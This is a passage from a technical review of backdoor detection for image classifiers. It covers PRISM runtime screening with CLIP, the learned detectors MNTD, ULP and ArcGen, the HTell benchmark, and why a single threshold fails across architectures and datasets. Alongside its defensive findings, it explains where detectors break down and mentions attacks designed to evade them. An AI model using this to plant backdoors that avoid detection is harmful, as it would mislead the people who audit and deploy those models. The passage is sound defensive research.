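Some defenders check a model's answers while it is in use. Chain-of-Scrutiny has the suspect model explain its reasoning step by step, then looks for a conflict between the reasoning and the answer. Detection therefore depends on the suspect model's own explanation. Hasan and Hossain cite detection rates of 79% to 95%, but also false positive rates as high as 60% on mathematical questions.

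Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, leave detection to a separate model that the defender trusts. Their system, PRISM, protects image classifiers with a vision-language model, usually CLIP, which can score how well an image matches a written class name.

Both models receive every incoming image. PRISM takes the label ŷ predicted by the suspect classifier and compares CLIP's score for that label with its highest score for any other:

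Δ = exp(S_ŷ − max S_i), taking the maximum over all classes i except ŷ

Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square makes the suspect model answer "speed limit". If CLIP's score is 1 for "speed limit" and 3 for "stop sign", Δ is e^(−2), or about 0.14. If Δ is below a threshold, PRISM replaces the suspect model's answer with CLIP's. If the suspect model had answered "stop sign", Δ would have been e², or about 7.4.

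CLIP is weak on some specialized tasks, so PRISM adapts during use. It averages the features of the images it accepts for each class, and its scores combine an image's similarity to this average with its similarity to the class name. It also learns a separate threshold for each class from the usual range of Δ. PRISM learns from the images that users send, but Xu and colleagues call it data-free because it needs no training images or labels.

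On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 96.4% to 0.8%, while average clean accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.2%. CLIP alone was 86.7% accurate. On traffic signs, CLIP alone was 25% accurate, yet PRISM kept the success rates of three attacks below 7% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points. The check took about 12.5 milliseconds per image, including the time to run both models.

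The protection depends on the second model having different weaknesses from the first. Xu and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor in CLIP as well. Attacks succeeded every time when the two backdoors shared both a trigger and a target, but less than 1% of the time when either differed. An attacker can also exploit CLIP without tampering with it, by writing the name of the target class on the image. This fooled CLIP alone in 60.1% of cases and PRISM in 15.6%.

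PRISM screens inputs but doesn't certify the model. It can react to a backdoor only when someone sends an image with the trigger, so a month without rejections might mean that the model is clean or that the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet. Rejections don't prove a backdoor either, because the suspect model may have made an ordinary mistake, or CLIP may have rejected a correct answer, which is a real possibility on a task where CLIP alone is usually wrong. Safer answers may satisfy a customer, but an auditor deciding whether to remove a model from a repository still needs a test of the model itself.

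## Why learned detectors fail on unfamiliar architectures and datasets

MNTD and ULP learn from shadow models, so they work best on suspect models that resemble those shadow models. A defender in an open setting can't count on that resemblance, because the suspect model may have a new architecture or unfamiliar training data. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift.

### From an AUC of 0.98 to guessing

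Yang and colleagues designed ArcGen after noticing that earlier detectors performed poorly on new architectures. They tested MNTD and ULP on traffic-sign models with patch triggers, using a small convolutional network (the simple CNN), SENet18, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. The table shows the AUC on each architecture. The second column is an inference from the scores and a similar experiment later in the paper.

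| Detector | Architectures of the shadow models | Simple CNN | SENet18 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Simple CNN | 0.976 | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.466 |
| MNTD | Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.967 | 0.862 | 0.740 | 0.529 |
| ULP | Simple CNN | 0.945 | 0.463 | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| ULP | Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.920 | 0.701 | 0.590 | 0.536 |

When trained only on the simple CNN, MNTD was nearly perfect on that architecture but close to chance on the other three. Adding SENet18 to the training set also raised its AUC on ResNet18, probably because the two networks have similar structures. The addition made little difference on MobileNetV2, which uses a different kind of convolution.

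Earlier work had been more optimistic. In their 2021 survey, Guo and colleagues wrote that ULP carried over to architectures with different depths and activation functions. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), which introduced MNTD, tested it on models that distinguish dogs from cats. The detector was trained on five of six architectures and tested on the sixth, with each architecture left out in turn. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90.

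Each of those scores comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so a change in one model's rank can move the AUC by up to 0.06. The six architectures also included two ResNets and two DenseNets, so for four of the "new" architectures, the shadow models included a similar architecture. That similarity can't fully explain the scores, because MNTD still scored 0.88 on MobileNet and 0.86 on GoogLeNet, which had no similar architecture among the shadow models. Training on five architectures instead of one or two may have helped, and so may the simpler two-class task.

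### Why architecture hides the backdoor

Yang and colleagues plotted each model's list of outputs for the queries as a point using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar lists close together. The points clustered by architecture. A MobileNetV2 and a simple CNN produced very different outputs for the same queries, whether or not the models had backdoors.

This is plausible because the queries resemble noise. Training teaches a model to classify photographs of traffic signs, but it doesn't directly determine how the model responds to noise-like images. That response depends partly on how the network processes images in general, which varies with the architecture.

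Yang and colleagues also cite differences in test accuracy, which appear between almost every pair of architectures, as a rough sign that the architectures' outputs differ, but accuracy is a poor guide. Clean ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 models averaged 97.0% and 96.8% accuracy on traffic signs, yet a version of MNTD trained on ResNet18 and two other architectures had an AUC of only 0.57 on MobileNetV2.

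A difference between architectures doesn't necessarily lower a detector's AUC. Suppose a detector reads two probabilities from each model. In architecture A, clean models give (0.2, 0.3) and backdoored ones give (0.4, 0.3), so the detector learns to give higher scores to models with a higher first probability. If clean models of architecture B give (0.6, 0.1) and backdoored ones give (0.8, 0.1), all the scores are higher, but backdoored models still rank above clean ones. The AUC on architecture B is 1, and the defender only needs a new threshold.

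Now suppose the backdoored models of architecture B give (0.6, 0.3) instead. The backdoor changes the second number, which the detector has learned to ignore, so clean and backdoored models get the same score and no threshold can separate them. An AUC near 0.5 on a single architecture suggests this second problem. In one of the later tests, ULP's AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.32, which means it usually scored clean models higher than backdoored ones. The pattern it associated with backdoors was therefore more common in clean models of that architecture.

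### What changes with the dataset

A new dataset can make a detector impossible to run, even if the architecture is familiar, because the detector's queries are images of a fixed size. A query has 784 numbers (28 × 28) for a greyscale MNIST model, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 model, and 150,528 for a typical ImageNet model. A defender can resize a query, but this may destroy the fine pattern that made it useful.

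The number of classes causes a harder problem. With k queries and c classes, the detector's classifier receives k × c probabilities. Ten queries produce 20 numbers for a model that tells dogs from cats, 100 for CIFAR-10, 430 for the 43 traffic signs and 10,000 for a model with 1,000 classes. A classifier with 100 inputs can't accept 430, so a detector built for CIFAR-10 models can't be used on traffic-sign models. Guo and colleagues list this as a weakness of MNTD.

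A defender could pad the shorter lists of probabilities with zeros, but the values still wouldn't be comparable across models. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each class 0.1 if there are ten classes and about 0.023 if there are 43, so a value that is normal for one model is suspicious for the other.

Two models can also have the same number of classes but different classes. In the usual order, the fourth probability is for "cat" in a CIFAR-10 model and for the digit 3 in an MNIST model. A query that resembles part of a handwritten digit may bring out a backdoor in a digit model but not in a model trained on animals and vehicles. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that a detector of this type built for CIFAR-10 can't judge an MNIST model, although both have ten classes. The defender has to train new shadow models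 whenever the dataset changes.

MNTD works on many kinds of data if the defender retrains it for each one. Separate detectors for images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews achieved an AUC above 0.9 in all but one of nine tests. Preparing the detector for MNIST took about 14 hours, mostly to train 4,096 shadow models.

They also tested a milder change of data. To inspect MNIST models, they trained the shadow models on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, after enlarging its images from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels. To inspect CIFAR-10 models, they hand-picked ten TinyImageNet classes to match the CIFAR-10 classes and shrank the images to CIFAR-10's size.

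| Suspect models | Trigger | AUC with the same dataset | AUC with the substitute dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| MNIST | Blended | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.955 | 0.938 |

The substitute data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 for the digits and by up to 0.09 for CIFAR-10. This is encouraging for a defender who can find similar data. But the designers had already removed the differences in image size, number of classes and meaning. They could do this only because they knew what the suspect models classified.

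The number of classes can also affect detectors that don't learn from shadow models. Reviewers of the MM-BD paper noted that the method's false positive rate was relatively high on datasets with few classes, and Wang and colleagues accepted the criticism. MM-BD compares the most extreme class with the others, so in a ten-class model it has only nine classes from which to estimate what is normal.

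### How ArcGen makes architectures look alike

ArcGen tries to remove the influence of architecture from the detector's inputs. The defender first trains clean and backdoored shadow models with several architectures. As in MNTD, the backdoors have random patterns, sizes and degrees of transparency. The defender plants each backdoor in every architecture, so each set of models shares a trigger and target class.

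The queries q go to a shadow model m, which returns its probabilities m(q). ArcGen then passes these through two extra layers, called alignment layers:

e = al(m(q))

The result, e, is a new list of the same length. A small detector takes e as input and outputs a suspicion score for the model. Training adjusts the queries, the alignment layers and the detector together so that the scores separate clean models from backdoored ones.

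Extra layers alone wouldn't make ArcGen ignore architecture, so Yang and colleagues add a second small network, the architecture discriminator. It reads e and predicts which architecture the shadow model has. Training improves the discriminator's predictions while changing the queries and alignment layers to make those predictions worse. If L_detect is the detector's error and L_arch is the discriminator's error, the queries and alignment layers minimise

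L_detect − λL_arch

where λ sets the importance of hiding the architecture. Yang and colleagues use λ = 1. In the ideal case with three equally common architectures, the discriminator can do no better than give each a probability of one third. The alignment layers could achieve this by producing the same list for every model, but then the detector couldn't tell clean models from backdoored ones and L_detect would be large.

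Gradient reversal trains the discriminator and the alignment layers in one pass through the networks. It leaves the alignment layers' outputs unchanged on the way to the discriminator, then reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. The gradient that makes the discriminator more accurate therefore changes the alignment layers in ways that make it less accurate.

The discriminator compares whole groups of models. The lists for ResNet18 and SENet18 could cover the same range overall while a particular backdoor still ended up in different places. ArcGen uses the matched sets to correct this. For each pair of models k and l with the same backdoor but different architectures, it computes the cosine distance:

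1 − (e_k · e_l) / (|e_k||e_l|)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Every five rounds of training, ArcGen adjusts the queries and alignment layers to reduce the average distance within each set.

ArcGen sets randomly chosen weights in each shadow model to zero during training. Yang and colleagues call this architecture randomization, because a network with missing connections acts a little like a different network. Zeroing weights doesn't change the type or order of the layers, so it imitates only a small part of the variety among real architectures. Zeroing too many would also damage the model's accuracy and its backdoor.

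This procedure doesn't guarantee success on a new architecture, because the discriminator can hide only the differences among the architectures used in training. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class, but the theorem doesn't show that training on three architectures will find a function that also works for a fourth.

The procedure also depends on backdoors leaving a common trace in different architectures. Yang and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models with a penalty that pushed ArcGen's features for different architectures apart. The models stayed accurate on clean images, but the attack success rate remained near zero. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that most backdoor traces don't depend on architecture. However, the experiment used only five sets of three models, and its features came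 from a network already trained to ignore architecture. The result may show only that the penalty interfered with planting the backdoor.

### Results on 16,896 models

Yang and colleagues used 16,896 models in their evaluation. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they trained the detectors on the simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18, then tested them on those architectures and three new ones. The table shows the AUC for patch triggers.

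| Dataset | Detector | Familiar architectures, average | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | MNTD | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Traffic signs | ULP | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Traffic signs | ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MNIST | MNTD | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| MNIST | ULP | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| MNIST | ArcGen | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
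| CIFAR-10 | MNTD | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ULP | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ArcGen | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

ArcGen had the highest AUC on every new architecture, though sometimes by a small margin. Yang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 42.5%, which matches the difference between MNTD's AUC of 0.546 and ArcGen's 0.971 on MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models with blended triggers.

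On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the detectors ArcGen and MNTD were trained on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 models. They were then tested on SENet18, ShuffleNetV2 and three vision transformers, which compare patches of an image instead of using convolutions. For patch triggers, ArcGen's AUC on the new architectures averaged 0.86. MNTD's averaged 0.76, only 0.07 below its average on familiar ones, so a new architecture doesn't always lower MNTD's performance to chance.

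MNTD may also be better than these comparisons suggest. In its designers' own tests, its AUC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 was 0.92, although the defender had only 2% of the training data and the shadow models were just 39% accurate. In the ArcGen tests, Yang and colleagues gave the defender 45% of the data, yet MNTD scored only about 0.7 on the three architectures it had trained on. The clean models of those architectures were 86% to 92% accurate, compared with about 61% for the network in the original tests. MNTD may have scored lower because more capable networks are harder to inspect, or because Yang and colleagues tuned it less carefully than their own method.

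ArcGen's AUC of 0.62 on EfficientNetB0 traffic-sign models may have causes besides unfamiliarity. MM-BD, which doesn't learn from any architecture, scored only 0.49 on the same models. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.94 on ResNet18 and 0.45 on EfficientNetB0, and its scores on the vision transformers were close to chance. *Lie Detector* (2025) reports that MM-BD and two other detectors gave inconsistent results across datasets and architectures, with false positive rates as high as 50%. Some architectures seem difficult for any detector based on the assumption that backdoors look the same everywhere.

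ArcGen's average AUC was 12.5 to 17.9 percentage points higher than MM-BD's, depending on the dataset. But ArcGen had hundreds of shadow models and almost half of the training data, while MM-BD had neither.

### Unfamiliar attacks

The suspect model's backdoor may also differ from those in the shadow models. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) argues that shadow models can't effectively cover every way an attacker might pair source classes with target classes. In a ten-class model, an attacker using a single trigger can leave each class alone or redirect it to any of the other nine, which gives almost 10 billion possible attacks.

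A detector doesn't necessarily need training examples of every type of backdoor. MNTD was trained only on backdoors with a single target class, but it still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all-to-all attacks against models trained on digits, photographs and electricity use.

In the ArcGen experiments, a new architecture hurt MNTD much more than a new attack did. None of the shadow models had a warping trigger, but MNTD's AUC on warping attacks against traffic-sign models was 0.999 for SENet18 and 1.000 for ResNet18, both familiar architectures. On the three new architectures, it was 0.83, 0.63 and 0.61. Su and colleagues had blamed unfamiliar attacks for MNTD's poor results in their tests of Model X-ray, but these figures suggest that unfamiliar attacks aren't always the main problem.

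MNTD's near-perfect scores may partly reflect differences in training instead of the backdoor itself. The warping attack has its own training procedure, which the clean models didn't use.

### Which parts of ArcGen matter

Yang and colleagues removed parts of ArcGen one at a time and repeated the traffic-sign test. The table shows the AUC for patch triggers on one familiar architecture (the simple CNN) and the three new ones.

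| Version | Simple CNN | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.994 | 0.944 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
| Without weight masking | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.790 | 0.619 |
| Without the matched-backdoor loss | 0.995 | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Without the discriminator loss | 0.995 | 0.892 | 0.771 | 0.625 |
| Without either loss | 0.969 | 0.591 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Without alignment layers | 0.508 | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.524 |

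Either loss alone gives most of ArcGen's gain in accuracy over MNTD. With both losses removed, ArcGen is about as accurate as MNTD, so the extra layers don't help unless training makes their output less dependent on architecture. On EfficientNetB0, removing only the weight masking or only one of the losses made almost no difference.

In the last version, Yang and colleagues moved the alignment layers into the detector instead of deleting them. This kept the same layers in the network but applied the two losses directly to the suspect model's probabilities, so only changes to the queries could hide the architecture. Training did not converge, and the detector performed close to chance even on the simple CNN, where MNTD had an AUC of 0.97.

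### Choosing the training architectures

The choice of shadow models can matter as much as the choice of detector. Yang and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign test with eight sets of training architectures, none of which included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0. The last four columns of the table show the AUC on those two architectures.

| Training architectures | ArcGen, ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen, EfficientNetB0 | MNTD, ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD, EfficientNetB0 |
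|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
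| All four | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Both detectors did better with every set that included MobileNetV2 than with either set that lacked it. MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are all efficient networks with convolutions that process each channel separately. An architecture can therefore be new to a detector without being very different from those the detector trained on.

Using more architectures improved results on average, but not always. Adding the simple CNN to the best set of three lowered ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.90 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. One possibility is that the simple CNN differs so much from the others that hiding its differences also removes useful information about backdoors.

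The main experiment used one of the two shadow-model sets without MobileNetV2. Replacing the simple CNN in that set with MobileNetV2 raised MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 from 0.52 to 0.82, almost as high as ArcGen's 0.84 with the original set. A defender who can guess what kind of network they will need to check may gain nearly as much from choosing suitable shadow models as from switching to ArcGen.

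Someone facing a truly unfamiliar architecture can't make this comparison, because it requires models of that architecture already known to be clean or backdoored. Holding back one familiar architecture as a test gives only a rough idea of how a detector will do on a new one, since success on one architecture doesn't guarantee success on another. When trained on all four training architectures, ArcGen scored 0.92 on ShuffleNetV2 and 0.73 on EfficientNetB0.

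### New architectures and new data together

Yang and colleagues ran a limited test of changing the architecture and dataset together. They trained ArcGen and MNTD on models of ten ImageNet classes, then used them to inspect models of ten other ImageNet classes, some with familiar architectures and some with new ones. The table compares the average AUC for each group with the averages from the earlier ImageNet test, which used the same classes for training and inspection.

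| Detector and trigger | Familiar architecture, same classes | Familiar architecture, new classes | New architecture, same classes | New architecture, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, patch | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MNTD, blended | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ArcGen, patch | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| ArcGen, blended | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ArcGen remains effective without precise knowledge of the training data, and it beat MNTD on average. However, new classes lowered both detectors' average AUC by 0.08 to 0.12 on new architectures, while hardly affecting it on familiar ones. Testing new classes and new architectures separately would have made both detectors look more reliable than they were.

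This was still a mild version of an open setting, because both sets of classes came from the same collection of photographs and the models had the same input size and ten classes each. The number of classes had to stay the same because ArcGen, like MNTD and ULP, works only with a fixed number of classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender must retrain the detector for a task with a different number of classes, and call detection across such tasks an open challenge.

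Retraining a detector for each new dataset is slow. Training the shadow models for one dataset took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, and training ArcGen itself on the traffic-sign models took another 3.5 hours. A defender can then reuse the detector for different architectures on the same dataset. But an auditor with models from 1,000 datasets would need about five and a half years to train the shadow models on the same machine, even if suitable data were available for each dataset.

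## Why one threshold does not fit all models

ArcGen is designed to remove the influence of architecture from its scores, but most detectors are not. A typical detector may separate clean and backdoored models well when they all share an architecture and a dataset, but it can still do badly when a defender applies one threshold to different kinds of models.

### Two pairs and one threshold

Suppose a detector scores models from two architecture-dataset pairs: ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 (pair A) and EfficientNet models trained on traffic signs (pair B). In pair A, clean models score 1 on average and backdoored models score 3. In pair B, clean models average 3 and backdoored models average 5. Scores in each of these four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented.

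A defender who knows which pair a model belongs to can use a threshold of 2 for pair A and 4 for pair B. Each threshold is two standard deviations from the average on either side of it, so both pairs have a TPR of 97.7% and an FPR of 2.3%. The table compares these rates with those of a single threshold for a collection with half its models from each pair.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged, A | Backdoored models flagged, B | Overall TPR | Clean models flagged, A | Clean models flagged, B | Overall FPR |
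|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A, 4 for B | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

No single threshold works, because backdoored models in pair A score in the same range as clean models in pair B. A threshold of 4 catches only half of the backdoored models because it misses nearly all of those in pair A. A threshold of 2 catches the pair A models but flags nearly every clean model in pair B.

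The AUC also falls, from 0.998 within each pair to about 0.87 in the mixture, which is the average over three cases. Half of the time, a randomly chosen backdoored model and a randomly chosen clean one come from the same pair, and the backdoored one scores higher with a probability of 0.998. A quarter of the time, the backdoored model comes from B and the clean one from A, and the backdoored one almost always scores higher. In the remaining quarter, the backdoored model comes from A and the clean one from B, and each is equally likely to score higher.

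An unbalanced collection can hide the failure. If 95% of the models came from pair A, the pooled AUC would be 0.97 and a threshold of 2 would have an overall FPR of only 7%. That threshold would still flag 98% of the clean models in pair B.

One threshold works for both pairs if the defender subtracts from each model's score the average clean score for its pair. To calculate that average, the defender needs clean models from the same pair.

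This problem arises in practice with HTell, for which Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 for ten-class models and 0.081 for 43-class models, although both had the same type of backbone and head. The largest of ten class means is always at least 0.1, so the 43-class threshold would flag every ten-class model, including clean ones. Rescaling by the number of classes doesn't help much, since the ten-class threshold is about 1.8 times the even share (1/10) and the 43-class threshold is about 3.5 times the even share (1/43).

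### The HTell benchmark

To test HTell, Yu and colleagues assembled more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 14 architectures, 4 datasets and 21 types of attack. In the main part, they used two small networks for MNIST, the same seven architectures for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and four for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The vision transformer appears only with TinyImageNet, so if a detector does badly on it, we can't tell from the results whether the architecture or the dataset is responsible.

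Several older detectors are slow, so Yu and colleagues compared them with HTell on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They re-tuned each older detector's threshold for every architecture-dataset pair, using a separate set of 1,455 backdoored and 150 clean models. In the invented example, this would mean thresholds of 2 for pair A and 4 for pair B. Any remaining errors come from overlapping scores within a pair or from thresholds that didn't carry over to new models of the same kind.

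Each result in the table gives the TPR first and the FPR second, in per cent. FeatureRE searches for a trigger's effect on the model's features and needs clean images.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet | All models | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100 / 0 | 52.8 / 18.2 | 54.2 / 12.8 | 61.1 / 15.9 | 47.2 / 15.1 | Over 24 hours on TinyImageNet |
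| FeatureRE | 75.0 / 0 | 27.6 / 11.7 | 38.9 / 12.1 | 69.3 / 15.9 | 44.0 / 11.6 | 3.3 hours |
| DF-TND | 40.0 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 4.5 | 7.1 / 9.0 | 0.7 / 2.3 | 7.3 / 9.1 | 2.5 hours |
| DQ | 15.0 / 45.0 | 52.4 / 7.6 | 65.2 / 22.0 | 42.5 / 4.5 | 57.8 / 15.5 | 0.22 milliseconds |
| FreeEagle | 35.0 / 10.0 | 25.7 / 16.9 | 43.8 / 12.1 | 15.7 / 6.8 | 35.0 / 12.5 | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 60.0 / 22.7 | 31.9 / 26.0 | 40.4 / 15.4 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 35.1 / 19.4 | 7 minutes |
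| BARBIE | 95.0 / 15.0 | 86.2 / 62.3 | 86.7 / 61.5 | 92.1 / 68.2 | 87.9 / 59.1 | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 100 / 0 | 98.1 / 3.9 | 99.0 / 1.1 | 99.3 / 0 | 99.0 / 1.7 | 12 milliseconds |

On the full set of models, HTell's results were almost the same, at 99.0% and 2.1%.

At least two of the published figures must be wrong. Neural Cleanse's overall TPR is lower than its TPR on any of the four datasets, which is impossible for an average. Weighting the four results by the number of models gives about 56%. MM-BD's FPR of 22.7% on MNIST is also impossible, because with 20 clean models the rate must be a multiple of 5%. Neither error affects the top of the ranking.

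FreeEagle and BARBIE did far worse here than in their original evaluations, where FreeEagle caught at least 97% of models with ordinary patch triggers and BARBIE's FPR stayed below 4%. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR gives a rough score for comparing the detectors, with zero equivalent to guessing. HTell scored 97 points, DQ 42, BARBIE 29 and FreeEagle 23. DQ only compares average weights, yet it scored higher than BARBIE and FreeEagle, which take minutes or hours.

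The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older detectors. BARBIE gets credit for flagging a backdoored model, but the others also have to name the right target class. The table shows each detector at only one threshold. Yu and colleagues aimed for an FPR below 5% when they set HTell's threshold, but they give no target for the others. At a stricter threshold, BARBIE might have a lower TPR and far fewer false alarms. The overall results mostly reflect one dataset, since 62% of the backdoored models classify traffic signs.

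HTell's speed advantage is easier to accept. Yu and colleagues report that it is more than 30,000 times faster than gradient-based detectors, which matches the comparison with MM-BD, the fastest of them. Even on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, HTell took 83 milliseconds per model. These times don't include calibration.

### The same detector on different architectures

The next table shows the TPR and FPR for CIFAR-10 models with eight patch triggers. Each row covers 32 backdoored and 20 clean models. Yu and colleagues kept the settings from the main comparison.

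| Architecture | DQ | MM-BD | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59.4 / 10 | 87.5 / 15 | 100 / 40 | 96.9 / 0 |
| VGG16 | 3.1 / 0 | 18.8 / 40 | 96.9 / 5 | 100 / 5 |
| GoogLeNet | 100 / 10 | 6.3 / 50 | 34.4 / 80 | 100 / 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.9 / 0 | 25.0 / 10 | 100 / 30 | 96.9 / 0 |
| PreactResNet-18 | 0 / 10 | 46.9 / 20 | 43.8 / 60 | 96.9 / 5 |

BARBIE was nearly as good as HTell on VGG16, but on GoogLeNet it flagged clean models more than twice as often as backdoored ones. MM-BD had the same problem on VGG16 and GoogLeNet. Moving the threshold is unlikely to help much in these cases, because the detector tends to score clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

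Detection rates also depend on the dataset. On VGG16 models that classify traffic signs, MM-BD caught 85% of the backdoored models and flagged 15% of the clean ones, a large improvement on its CIFAR-10 result. In a separate test on all-to-all attacks, a modified version of DQ caught 2 of 50 backdoored VGG16 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 46 of 50 trained on traffic signs.

Even a change in network size can make a detector less accurate. MM-BD flagged 3 of 20 clean models for ResNet-18, 3 of 20 for ResNet-34 and 19 of 20 for ResNet-50. BARBIE's detections fell from 44 of 48 on ResNet-18 to 22 on ResNet-34 and 13 on ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues suggest that BARBIE's search may need more steps on larger networks, which would make it even slower.

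### An architecture missing from calibration

HTell's results varied much less, but its designers also built the benchmark and calibrated HTell's probes, statistic and threshold on the benchmark's architectures. The main test therefore can't show how well HTell would work on an architecture that wasn't used for calibration.

A smaller test suggests that settings can carry over between similar architectures. Yu and colleagues used two attacks designed to evade detection to backdoor several types of network, including ResNet-20 and VGG11, which are not among the benchmark's listed architectures. They kept the settings from the main comparison, so HTell presumably used those for similar networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG16. It caught 43 of 44 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2 of 44 clean ones. However, a defender may receive a network that is not similar to any with existing settings.

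In other experiments, using the wrong type of probe on EfficientNet (uniform instead of normally distributed) lowered HTell's TPR from 96.8% to 62.5% and raised its FPR from 0% to 10%. A defender can usually tell which type to use by passing noise images through the backbone, but SqueezeNet is an exception, and a new architecture could be another.

The choice of statistic matters less. If Yu and colleagues had used the mean response for every architecture, including PreactResNet-18, the FPR would have been 5.2% overall instead of 2.1%, and 10.9% on CIFAR-10.

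A defender can't check the threshold for a new architecture without models of that architecture. Yu and colleagues didn't rely on old thresholds even for some small changes. They trained 15 more calibration models to test ResNet-18 and VGG16 models with weights stored as 8-bit numbers. Many people download compressed models of this kind, so an auditor might need separate settings for each format as well as each architecture.

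### Clean models that differ only by chance

Clean models with the same architecture and training dataset can have different scores. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two clean models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but have very different weights.

One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If a programmer swaps the third and seventh units of a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network gives exactly the same answers, but a detector that always reads the third row of weights gets different numbers. Training from a new seed can produce any order of the units.

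Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector that had this problem. It learns from examples which individual weights distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. Its AUC was 0.71 on CIFAR-10 models trained from random starting weights. When the researchers sorted the weights in each block before comparing models, so that the order of the units no longer mattered, the AUC rose to 1.0. For vision transformers trained on traffic signs, it rose from 0.44 to 0.90.

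However, sorting the weights made detection worse for models adapted from the same pretrained network. Those models share a starting point, so a weight's position carries information that sorting discards. The AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. A defender therefore needs to know how a model was trained as well as what kind of model it is.

Yu and colleagues think varied seeds may be the main reason for BARBIE's false alarms on their benchmark, though they didn't test this separately. Some clean models also learn accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, which further widens the range of normal scores.

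This variation makes it risky to set a threshold from a few clean models. HTell's calibration set has 85 clean models, or about seven for each of the 12 architectures in the main test if they are spread evenly. With seven models, a single false alarm means an FPR of 14%, so a defender can't directly check that the rate is below 5%. If the defender put the threshold just above the highest of seven clean scores, an eighth clean model would have a one-in-eight chance of exceeding it. HTell's actual FPR was much lower, probably because its clean and backdoored scores are far enough apart to allow a higher threshold.

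### A guarantee with a condition

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) proposed a certified backdoor detector (*CBD*), which sets the threshold in a way that puts a mathematical limit on false alarms. It needs a small set of clean images and the suspect model's architecture, but it only uses the model's predicted labels.

The defender takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes many copies of each with random noise added (1,024 in the experiments), and records how often the model gives each label. The defender then averages each label's frequency across the images. The largest of these averages is the local dominant probability (LDP).

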